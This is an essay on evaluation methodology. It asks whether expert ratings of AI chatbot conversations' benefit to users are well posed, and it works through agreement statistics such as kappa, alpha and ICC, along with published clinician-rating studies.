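# Expert disagreement on identical transcripts as a test of whether benefit judgments are well posed

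## What the test asks and how agreement is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots, and researchers who study them, often want to know whether a conversation helped the user. Most users never report back, so evaluators ask clinicians, counselors or other professionals to read the transcript and rate how much the chatbot's replies helped. They use the ratings to compare models or to check automated graders. Experts often rate the same transcript differently. Evaluators have tended to average these differences away as noise, but if competent people cannot agree whether the same replies helped, the transcript may not be enough to determine the answer. Testing whether the question is well posed means measuring how far the experts agree, finding out whether their disagreement depends on the expert, the conversation or missing information, and comparing the judgments they agree on with what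 users report.

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has cancelled dinner with her sister again because she couldn't face going out, and asks whether that makes her a bad sister. The chatbot replies that it doesn't, that everybody needs a quiet night sometimes, and that she might send her sister a short message in the morning. She thanks it and says she feels better. Two clinicians read the transcript correctly but rate it differently. One rates it as helpful because the woman felt less guilty afterwards and had a small practical step to take. The other rates it as unhelpful because "again" suggests a habit of withdrawing, and a reply that makes withdrawal comfortable tends to reinforce the habit.

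Each clinician has made a benefit judgment, meaning a rating of whether, or how much, a conversation or a response in it helped or would help the user. A benefit judgment is well posed when the transcript and a standard the experts share limit the answer to a narrow range. On a five-point scale, a spread from 4 to 5 would be narrow enough, but a spread from 2 to 5 would not. The judgment about the cancelled dinner is not well posed because the transcript leaves out how often the woman cancels and the clinicians mean different things by "helped".

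Whether a judgment is well posed is separate from whether it is true. There may be a fact about whether the woman was better off a month later for having had this conversation, and her sister might even know it, but the judgment is still ill posed if nobody could work that fact out from the transcript. A panel can also share a clear standard, apply it easily to the transcript, and be wrong about what helps people.

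The same experts can be asked one well-posed question and one ill-posed question about the same conversations. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three licensed clinicians read 75 test conversations about suicide and self-harm and judged whether the chatbot's last reply met specific written criteria, such as giving the user a crisis line. Their agreement was 0.64 on kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The same clinicians also rated 492 individual chatbot messages as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and as fit or unfit to send. Kappa fell to about 0.03 and 0.05 on those questions, and Rein and colleagues withdrew the labels. Kappa can be low for purely statistical reasons when nearly all the ratings are alike, so the size of the drop calls for some caution. Still, the drop came when the same clinicians were asked to judge something different.

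### Four causes of disagreement

Sometimes the transcript lacks a fact that clinicians need to judge the reply. The reply was sensible if the woman works nights and cancelled after a double shift, but probably not much use if she has turned down every invitation since March. Closer reading can't supply the missing fact, so each clinician guesses, and the guesses differ. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on rating tasks in language processing, gives a similar example from hate speech. Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, and the text alone may not show that.

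In other cases the question doesn't specify a standard that the experts share. "Did this help?" can mean relief tonight or an easier dinner next month, so the two clinicians may be answering different questions. In DistressBench, for example, some criteria asked whether the chatbot had recognized the user's distress, and the three clinicians gave the same verdict on only 75.1% of them, the lowest figure for any of the seven kinds of criterion. Rein and colleagues found that hints of distress were not harder to agree on, since the clinicians agreed slightly more on conversations where the user only hinted at it (79.3%) than on those where the user stated it outright (74.0%). Making the criteria more specific didn't seem to help either, since agreement was about the same for criteria that quoted the user's own words (75.1%) as for the rest (75.2%). Rein and colleagues instead attribute the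 disagreement to a gap in the guidelines. A criterion requiring the reply to identify a possible suicide attempt can mean that the reply has to name the danger, or that acting on it is enough, and the guidelines didn't specify which. They blame this gap rather than any irreducible subjectivity in clinical judgment. They reached this explanation by elimination and have not yet repeated the ratings with corrected guidelines, so it is promising but still needs a direct test.

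Several answers can be reasonable even when raters know the facts and agree on the standard. Suppose the clinicians learn that the woman has cancelled three times this month, and agree that what counts is whether the exchange made her likelier to see her sister. One might rate the reply mildly helpful because of the suggested message, while the other gives more weight to the reassurance and rates it neutral. Each would call the other's rating defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a "response set", where the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. A forced choice can hide a consensus. Imagine that every expert on a panel thinks yes and no are both reasonable for a certain reply, and that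 60% pick yes when forced to choose. Two experts picked at random will then match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although they all hold the same view.

Experts may also disagree because one of them makes a mistake. A tired clinician might skim past the line about messaging the sister, or click 2 when they meant 4. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of why annotators disagree, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Those annotators were not clinicians judging benefit, and some of their inconsistency may have come from indeterminate items, where a person can choose differently at different times without making a mistake.

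If experts disagree only because one of them made a slip, the judgment is still well posed. The transcript and the standard determine an answer, so the clinician can correct the rating by rereading the transcript. The judgment is ill posed when a fact is missing, when the experts share no standard, or when several answers are reasonable, because even a perfectly attentive expert would have no single answer to find.

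Other researchers have used similar categories. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2023 scheme for offensive language that separates sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Benefit judgments probably do not need a separate category for identity, because an expert's training and background affect the judgment through the standard the expert applies and the guesses the expert makes about missing facts.

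The practical argument in Harvey and colleagues applies here too, since problems that look alike in the finished ratings can need different fixes. Raters who lack a fact need a longer transcript or some of the user's history, and raters who lack a standard need a better question. A second reading catches slips. When several answers are reasonable, nothing needs fixing, and the honest course is to record the range. The causes also overlap because, as Xu and Jurgens note, the same text can be ambiguous under one wording of the task and unambiguous under another.

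### What experts believe before they read

When a transcript leaves out something important, experts fall back on their priors. A prior is what an expert believes about such users, such replies or AI advice before reading the transcript. A clinician who has spent years treating social anxiety may expect reassurance to backfire. One who has staffed a crisis line may expect a kind word at midnight to do some good. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to separate what an expert brought along from what the page supplied. In its odds form it reads:

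posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3:1 that the user benefited correspond to a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this transcript if the conversation helped, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conversation did not.

If the two clinicians have opposite prior odds that the conversation helped, 3:1 and 1:3, one starts at 75% and the other at 25%. A closing "thank you, I feel better" is weak evidence, because people who got nothing from a conversation often say it too, out of politeness. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the optimist moves from odds of 3 to 3.6, or 78%, and the sceptic moves from 0.33 to 0.4, or 29%. They were 50 percentage points apart before reading the transcript, and they are still about 50 points apart afterwards.

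In a longer version of the transcript, the woman comes back ten days later and writes that she sent the message, had dinner with her sister and has cancelled nothing since. If a transcript like that is twenty times as likely after a helpful conversation as after an unhelpful one, the optimist's odds that the conversation helped rise to 60 and the sceptic's to 6.7, which are probabilities of 98% and 87%. The clinicians still differ, but both now believe that the conversation helped, mostly because of what they read.

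Many rating forms ask for a yes or no. If the two clinicians each answer yes whenever they put the probability above one half, they will give opposite answers on every transcript with a likelihood ratio between one third and 3, and the same answer on all others. Such disagreement shows that the evidence in the transcript is too weak to overcome the difference between the clinicians' prior probabilities.

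High agreement, however, does not prove that the transcript supports the judgment. Suppose two clinicians both start at odds of 3:1, or 75%, and read the weak transcript. Both end at 78% and tick yes, so they agree perfectly, even though the transcript moved each of them by only three points. A panel from a single clinic or school of therapy could do this on item after item. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators in general can agree with one another while applying the same flawed assumptions. To interpret agreement, one also has to know where the experts started.

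The arithmetic assumes that both clinicians assign the same likelihood ratio to the same words, but real experts may not. Someone who treats anxiety may see quick relief as a bad sign, and then the woman's thank-you moves the two clinicians' judgments in opposite directions. More text of the same kind would not make them agree, because they disagree about what counts as evidence of help.

### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

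Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same rating. With a larger panel, evaluators usually average this share over all pairs of experts. The figure is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. Two people who each marked 77% of replies "desirable" at random, without reading the transcripts, would still agree about 65% of the time (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23).

Cohen's kappa removes that part. It measures chance-corrected agreement, the agreement beyond what the raters' overall rating frequencies would produce by chance:

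κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no question, Pe is the product of the two raters' rates of yes plus the product of their rates of no. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters.

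Unweighted kappa, the basic form, treats all disagreements alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close together. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review, scored the usability of AI models for geographic data. The largest disagreements were about access and deployment, where ratings were consistently one level apart. Unweighted kappa was lower there because it ignores how small those disagreements were, while weighted kappa was 0.912.

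Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, so the same formula applies to categories and numerical scales.

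For numerical scores many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between conversations / (variance between conversations + variance between experts + remaining variance)

The middle term in the denominator measures expert offset, an expert's constant tendency to rate higher or lower than the others. The "absolute agreement" version of the ICC includes that term, while the "consistency" version omits it on the view that a strict expert and a lenient one who rank conversations identically do not really disagree.

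These coefficients can differ widely on the same ratings. Suppose one expert rates three conversations 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague rates them 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same rating, so percent agreement is zero. Unweighted kappa is −0.29, alpha with squared distances is 0.55, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67, and the consistency ICC is 1. All five figures are correct. The two experts are interchangeable for ranking the conversations, but not for deciding which ones score at least 4, because the first expert passes two and the stricter one passes only one.

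Real panels show a smaller spread. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models had answered clinical questions correctly. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, while the same ratings gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.612 and an alpha of 0.598. When the physicians rated the questions' difficulty, alpha was only 0.208, which again shows how much a coefficient depends on what the experts judge.

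Researchers label these numbers by convention. For kappa, most follow Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff asked for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allowed tentative conclusions down to 0.667. In a common guide to the ICC, Koo and Li (2016) call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. These cutoffs have no mathematical basis, and Landis and Koch called their own arbitrary. The conventions also conflict. The German physicians' kappa of 0.612 is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but their alpha of 0.598, from the same ratings, is too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

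### Working through OpenAI's 71–77%

The best-known agreement figure for AI replies to people in distress is a raw percentage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company change its chatbot's behavior around psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses from new and older models, and agreed on whether a response was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability. "Desirable" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "would help the user", since OpenAI had written detailed guides to the behavior it wanted, but the two are similar.

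Whether 71% to 77% agreement is high depends on the share of responses the clinicians marked desirable. OpenAI published neither that share nor a kappa, so the kappas below are calculated from its two percentages for two possible shares. They assume two raters who use "desirable" equally often.

| Share marked desirable (assumed) | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
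|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 77% | 65% | 0.18 | 0.35 |

If the clinicians marked half the responses desirable, their agreement was moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. If they marked 77% desirable, it was slight to fair, and random ratings at the same rate would have produced agreement within about six percentage points of the lower observed figure. At that rate, a given colleague would also have agreed with a clinician's "undesirable" rating only 37% to 50% of the time, which is more worrying because a safety evaluation is meant to find undesirable responses.

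If OpenAI took the word "fair" from Landis and Koch, the word may indicate how the responses were split between the two categories. For a single split to put both ends of the range in the fair band, about three quarters of the responses would have to fall in one category. This is guesswork, and assuming a single split is a simplification. The same clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, so the split must have varied between models.

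### When nearly all the ratings are alike

The table also shows that kappa can fall toward zero while percent agreement stays high. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. It can occur when most ratings are the same, because chance agreement rises and leaves less room for agreement beyond chance. In the German study, kappa fell furthest below percent agreement for the two AI models that answered the fewest questions correctly, with only about one answer in seven right. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters matched on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was exactly zero. Kappa is zero whenever one of two raters gives every item the same score, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement.

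DistressBench has the clearest case of disagreement among clinicians. The table gives Rein and colleagues' figures for four of their seven kinds of criterion. "Moralization" criteria require that the reply not shame or talk down to the user, and "disclaimers" criteria require it to say that it is not a clinician or a replacement for professional care.

| Kind of criterion | Share met | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
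|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.614 | 0.623 |
| Identification of distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.332 | 0.604 |
| Moralization | 90% | 85.9% | 0.206 | 0.828 |
| Disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.274 | 0.920 |

The identification row is a real counterpart to the OpenAI arithmetic. Agreement of 75.1%, with 75% of criteria met, gave a kappa of 0.332.

AC1, in the last column, is the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa. It has the same form but a different chance term, which shrinks as ratings become lopsided. For moralization, kappa's chance term is about 82% and AC1's is about 18%. Another remedy, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), depends only on the observed agreement. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes it as assuming equal prevalence and no bias, which for a yes-or-no question fixes chance agreement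 at one half. On OpenAI's figures, PABAK is 0.42 to 0.54 whatever the true share of desirable responses, and AC1 is 0.55 to 0.64 if that share was 77%.

Researchers disagree about whether AC1 or kappa is more trustworthy. Rein and colleagues consider AC1 the more accurate summary when ratings are very lopsided, and note that moralization and disclaimers are among the criteria on which their clinicians agreed most often. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares how two AI companies' models fail at recommending products, reports raw agreement of 95.1%, where chance alone would give 93.0%. It treats the resulting kappa of 0.29 as the more trustworthy figure.

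For a test of well-posedness, the second view has more merit than the DistressBench discussion suggests. The table can be used to calculate how often clinicians agreed on the rarer verdict. When one clinician judged that a reply moralized, a second agreed only about three times in ten, and the figure for disclaimers is about the same. When one judged that a reply had failed to de-escalate, a second agreed about eight times in ten. So the high agreement on moralization and disclaimers comes almost entirely from easy cases, and clinicians mostly disagreed on the few cases that required a decision. Those cases are too few to show that the question is ill posed, but they do mean that 92.8% agreement doesn't prove it is well posed. Adding transcripts with more failures would settle the matter better than calculating another coefficient.

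The ICC has a similar weakness. Suppose disagreement among experts contributes a variance of 0.2. If the conversations range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.83. If they are all middling, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.33, even though the experts disagree just as much.

Pooling can also raise a coefficient. Rein and colleagues found a kappa of 0.640 across all 2,908 of their clinicians' criterion judgments, but the average of the seven separate kappas was 0.434. Some kinds of criterion are nearly always met and others almost never, so two clinicians who know only this will agree far more often than the chance rate calculated from the pooled judgments. A single kappa for a mixed set of questions therefore overstates agreement on the harder ones.

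Researchers can also wrongly blame skewed ratings for a low kappa. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) built a simulated patient for testing diagnostic chatbots and asked three physicians to compare it with an older simulator. In each of 41 dialogues, the physicians chose which of two answers looked more like a real patient's, or called it a tie. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. Won and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence paradox, in which skewed ratings produce a low kappa even though raw agreement is high, and write that kappa was near zero "despite substantial raw agreement". But raw agreement was close to chance. The three pairs of physicians matched in 34.1%, 41.5% and 29.3% of dialogues, and blind choice among three equally likely options would produce a match in 33%. AC1, a coefficient meant to withstand skew, was only 0.06. The preferences were not especially skewed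 either, since each physician favored the new simulator in between 44% and 59% of dialogues. The paper adds that two out of three physicians reached a consensus in 70% of cases. If that means at least two gave the same answer, blind choice would produce such a consensus in 78% of cases.

A better clue is that one of the three physicians, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 dialogues as ties, mostly on complaints outside that specialty. On the remaining 19, AC1 rose to 0.48 and pairs of physicians agreed on 42% to 68% of dialogues. Won and colleagues conclude that the physicians lacked confidence outside their own fields and did not really disagree about what patients sound like. They may be right, but dropping every dialogue the gastroenterologist called a tie also removes any disagreement about whether those dialogues were ties. The physicians were judging realism, not benefit, but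 a panel rating support conversations could have the same problem if some of its members had seldom treated the kind of person in the transcript.

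## Choosing the question, the transcripts and the experts

Before anyone reads a transcript, the evaluator words the question, picks the conversations, recruits the panel and decides how the experts will work. These choices affect how much the experts agree, and a bad choice in any of them can make a well-posed question look ill posed, or the reverse.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording of the question matters. Three communication experts independently rated the same 200 text conversations, in which one side shares a personal trouble and the other tries to be supportive. The conversations came from four collections of 50, each with its own framework, a fixed set of questions rated on a scale of three, five or seven points. The frameworks had 21 questions in all, and each question applied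 to 50 conversations, so each expert gave 1,050 ratings. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in February 2026 (Northwestern University, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications*, 2026), but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

### What exactly the experts judge

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 2 and 5 counts nine times as much as one between 4 and 5. They calculated it for each of the three pairs of experts on every question. The values ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table shows eleven of the 21 questions, in shortened form.

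| Question | Framework | Median kappa of the three pairs | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much practical support, such as advice, did the responder give? | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.69, 0.81 |
| Does the response try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.74, 0.84 |
| How far did the supporter shift the focus to themselves? | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.52, 0.82 |
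| How far did the supporter ask questions and encourage the partner to say more? | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.62, 0.73 |
| How much effort did the responder put into writing? | Perceived Empathy | 0.66 | 0.64, 0.78 |
| Would reading the response make the person feel validated? | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 | 0.59, 0.69 |
| Would reading the response make the person feel understood? | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.51, 0.62 |
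| How far did the supporter use paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding? | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.37, 0.47 |
| How far did the supporter validate the partner's emotions? | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.25, 0.58 |
| Does the response communicate an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings? ("interpretations") | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.26, 0.62 |
| Were the responses easy to understand, and did the language seem accurate? | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.11, 0.41 |

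Kumar and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that experts can see advice and questions in a transcript but must partly guess what the supporter meant or how the listener felt. If so, agreement should be high on questions experts can answer by pointing to words in the transcript, and low on questions that require them to infer what somebody thought or felt.

That fits the questions at the top of the table, but not several of the others. Nobody can see from a written reply how much effort went into it, yet the experts agreed on effort about as well as on whether the supporter asked questions. They also had to infer whether the reply would make someone feel validated or understood, and their agreement on those questions was 0.65 and 0.60.

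One likely reason is that the experts formed a general impression of each reply and used it to answer all the questions about feelings. Kumar and colleagues used a statistic called the variance inflation factor to check how well each rating could be predicted from the others. A value above 10 means that the other ratings account for more than 90% of the variation in that rating, and eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions exceeded 10. The experts therefore answered the questions about feeling "understood", "validated", "accepted" and so on almost as if they were one question. Their agreement may have been about what usually makes people feel understood, which is a prior in the sense used above. The people who had shared the troubles often rated their own feelings differently from the experts.

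Paraphrasing is also an exception, but in the other direction: it is visible on the page, yet the experts' kappa for it was only 0.43. They agreed even less on whether the responses were easy to understand, possibly because most were readable and differed too little for kappa to be high.

On the "interpretations" question, two of the experts reached an agreement of 0.62 with each other, while the third reached only 0.26 and 0.29 with them. If understanding were invisible in a transcript, agreement should have been low for all three pairs. It seems more likely that one expert had a different threshold for what counts as understanding. One reply in the EPITOME collection included the sentence "Being alone is difficult", and the experts accepted it as a weak sign of understanding because it restated the person's situation. Another expert could easily have called it a platitude. Kumar and colleagues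 suggest that "demonstrating understanding" may be an ambiguous concept, which seems to explain the disagreement on these two questions better than hidden intentions do.

An evaluator should check that the transcript contains words relevant to a draft question and that the experts share a rule for turning those words into a rating. Questions about advice usually meet both conditions with little work, but questions about understanding may need a written rule.

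### How much training could change

Kumar and colleagues gave their experts only a brief overview of the frameworks and the same instructions that untrained online workers received. Communication researchers normally write a coding manual and train raters repeatedly until the raters reach a set level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their figures a conservative lower bound on what experts could achieve.

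Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, give some idea of how well raters can agree after training. They applied the three EPITOME questions to therapists' statements from real sessions. The raters were students with some background in psychology, not clinicians, and were trained in workshops with definitions, worked examples and group discussion. The ICC was 0.763 for interpretations and 0.826 for explorations.

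Those figures can't be set beside Kumar and colleagues' kappas as they stand, because they describe the average of three raters, and an average is more reliable than any one of the people behind it. The Spearman-Brown formula relates the two:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

R is the reliability of a single rater. Solving for R with k = 3 gives about 0.52 for interpretations and 0.61 for explorations. This kind of single-rater ICC is close in meaning to a kappa with squared weights, so the two can be roughly compared. Agreement on interpretations was higher than among Kumar and colleagues' experts (0.52 against 0.29), and agreement on explorations was lower (0.61 against 0.76). The two studies used different raters and transcripts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But the gap between the two questions was only 0.09, against 0.47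 among Kumar and colleagues' experts, which would be odd if those experts' low agreement on interpretations came from missing information that no transcript can contain.

The "lower bound" also needs a caveat, because Kumar and colleagues' three experts all co-wrote the paper and one had trained with another. Three equally qualified strangers might well have agreed less.

### Narrow questions and broad ones in other studies

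In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) broke support into nine small behaviors. They had an AI model reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and two raters from a university's professional counseling program judged 60 of the replies. For each behavior, the raters first marked whether it was present and then rated its strength from 1 to 4. This separates disagreement about whether a behavior occurred from disagreement about how strong it was.

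Chi and colleagues then grouped the behaviors into three scores. Weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing (offering the user another way to see the situation) and 0.40 for endorsing (mostly agreeing with the user about what caused the trouble or who was in the wrong). Endorsing ought to count as observable, since that agreement is in the words of the reply. Its kappa was probably low because a warm reply blurs the line between accepting a feeling and accepting the user's explanation of it. "Anyone would be hurt by that," for example, does some of both. The estimate for endorsing is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64, because it is based on only 60 replies.

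Experts can agree much less when asked for a broad preference. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), a study of AI replies based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), experts judged whether a selected reply was the one they preferred. Fleiss' kappa was near zero for every AI model, with a maximum of 0.123. When the experts instead judged the replies against named principles of CBT, which gave them shared criteria, alpha was as high as 0.43 on one principle, though that is still low.

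The widest gap in agreement between rating criteria comes from a study of surgery questions. In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues (2025) put 20 common questions about orthognathic surgery, which corrects the position of the jaws, to three chatbots. Three oral and maxillofacial surgeons rated the 60 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Their agreement was high on "clinical appropriateness" (kappa 0.931), lower on empathy (ICC 0.641) and lowest on overall quality (ICC 0.338).

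To rate "clinical appropriateness", the surgeons only had to say whether the answer appropriately recommended seeing a qualified professional. This is a narrower judgment than the name suggests, and it depends on whether the answer contains such a recommendation. The share of answers that each surgeon approved implies that all three agreed on 57 of the 60. The quality score, by contrast, combined quality, accuracy and comprehensiveness in one number from 1 to 5, so a surgeon who cared most about accuracy and one who cared most about completeness could fairly give the same answer different scores.

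Yüceer-Çetiner and colleagues suggest that quality is inherently subjective, but the ICC of 0.338 may also reflect the narrow range of their quality scores. The three chatbots had median scores of 4, 4 and 4.5, and no score fell below 3. A range that narrow lowers the ICC by itself, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Empathy scores ranged from 2 to 5 and had a higher ICC. Adding some plainly bad answers to the set would show how much of the low ICC is due to the question and how much to the sample.

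The question on which the surgeons agreed almost perfectly is also a less direct measure of benefit. An answer that doesn't mention seeing a surgeon may still serve someone well if they want to know how long the operation takes. The surgeons also rated single answers to stock questions, so the study can't show how well they would agree about a conversation.

### Whole conversations or single replies, real users or simulated ones

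If a transcript stops at the chatbot's reply, experts can only predict whether the reply would help, whereas a longer transcript also lets them see how the user responded. Seeing the response might improve agreement, but the extra turns also give the experts more to weigh up.

Kumar and colleagues' collections allow a rough comparison of short and long conversations. The Perceived Empathy conversations consist of one account of a personal situation and one reply, while the Lend an Ear conversations are four-minute chats with a median of 13 turns. Agreement about advice was 0.77 in the short exchanges and 0.69 in the long ones, where the experts rated only unsolicited advice. Agreement about validation fell much further, from 0.65 to 0.39. In a longer chat, a supporter can validate a feeling in one turn and dismiss it three turns later, and each expert has to decide how to weigh the two. But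 the question wording, scales and participants also differed, so length may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which trained raters reached an alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations, about the same as for short written messages.

An evaluator interested in whole conversations can reduce the problem by specifying how to combine the turns. For example, "Did the chatbot dismiss the user's feelings at any point?" has a clearer answer than "How far did the chatbot dismiss the user's feelings?"

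The choice between real and simulated users affects what the question means. In three of the four collections, people described troubles of their own or situations they had been asked to recall. In Lend an Ear, a simulated partner described a problem at work. There is no fact about whether a simulated user was helped, because no real person had the problem. Experts can judge only whether a person like that would have been helped, and they may picture different people. Simulated users are still convenient for questions about observable features of a transcript, such as whether it contains advice. Advice is as easy to find in a simulated conversation as in a real one, and an evaluator can produce as many transcripts as the test needs without risking anyone's privacy. But a later check against users' own reports requires real users.

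In all four of Kumar and colleagues' samples, people wrote the supportive replies. Replies from a single AI model may resemble one another more closely, which would lower the coefficients for the reason already given. The sample should therefore include clear failures and clear successes. Kumar and colleagues sampled three of their collections by earlier ratings, taking 10 conversations from the top quarter, 10 from the bottom quarter and 30 from the middle half. Chi and colleagues included replies with high and low endorsing scores because endorsing is less common than soothing. Such samples are better for testing a question, but the same level of agreement shouldn't be expected on a chatbot's ordinary conversations.

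### Which experts

Experts from different professions may look for different things in the same reply. Kumar and colleagues used three communication scholars, two of them senior professors and one a junior researcher. Under the guidance on good support that the research team wrote for its language models, supporters should acknowledge feelings before offering solutions and ask whether the person wants advice before giving any. The chatbot in the cancelled-dinner example would be at fault by that standard, because it suggested messaging the sister without first asking whether the woman wanted advice. A therapist who treats avoidance might consider that suggestion the best part of the reply, because it gives the woman a way to reconnect with her sister.

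A panel drawn from one school of practice can show whether a question is well posed for people who share that school's standard. To find out whether people outside the school share that standard, the evaluator needs to add a second school and include several experts from each. With only one expert per school, the evaluator can't tell a difference between schools from a difference between two people.

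Most evaluations don't come close to this. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI models' answers about health. Their tables show that 51 of the studies used only clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 used only one or two raters. They also found clinicians rating things outside their expertise, such as how easily a patient would understand an answer. The surgeons who scored chatbots for empathy were arguably doing the same.

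Ordinary readers are a poor substitute for experts. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, gave higher average ratings than their experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter's reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated the partner's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the partner to say more.

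In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way, even though their median kappa for dismissing emotions was only 0.49. Their disagreements were milder than you would expect from a kappa that low, so it's worth looking at what the experts disagreed about before declaring the question ill posed.

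If the aim is to learn whether a professional standard and a transcript together determine an answer, the raters have to know the standard. Experts can still be wrong about benefit, and a crowdworker may know better than a professor how a remark would feel to an ordinary person.

### How many experts

Two experts produce a single agreement figure, and if it's low there is no telling which of them is unusual. A third makes it possible to spot a pattern like the one for "interpretations", where two experts agreed and one did not. Three are still too few to estimate how much experts differ in general. If expert offsets follow a normal distribution and the evaluator could measure each one exactly, the standard error of their estimated variance would be

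variance × √(2 / (n − 1))

where n is the number of experts. With three experts the standard error is as large as the variance itself. With nine it is half as large, and getting it down to a quarter takes 33. More transcripts would sharpen the picture of these particular experts, but they wouldn't reveal how the next expert would rate.

Few evaluators can recruit 33 clinicians. A reasonable compromise is to recruit six to ten, treat the results as a description of that panel, and make only modest claims about the profession as a whole. The number of transcripts also matters, as the wide interval around Chi and colleagues' estimate of 0.40 shows.

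Evaluators with larger panels often report the reliability of the panel's average, which can mislead here. If a single expert's reliability is 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for the average of ten experts. That average is useful for ranking chatbots, but its higher reliability doesn't make the question well posed, because any one expert's answer still depends heavily on who that expert is. The single-rater figure is therefore the right one for this test.

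### Independent, blinded and complete ratings

Experts should rate transcripts alone and discuss them afterwards. If they discuss a transcript first, a confident colleague can persuade the others to agree when the text alone would not have. Kumar and colleagues' experts worked independently, then discussed five conversations to understand where they had disagreed. Such a discussion can improve the wording of a question, but testing the new wording requires fresh ratings on other transcripts.

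Blinding means hiding from the experts anything outside the transcript that might sway them, such as which chatbot wrote a reply or whether a chatbot wrote it at all. *Me vs. the machine?* reports an experiment in which ordinary participants rated the same piece of ChatGPT's advice, presented under two descriptions. Those who believed ChatGPT had written it rated it less effective and lower in quality than those who believed another online worker had.

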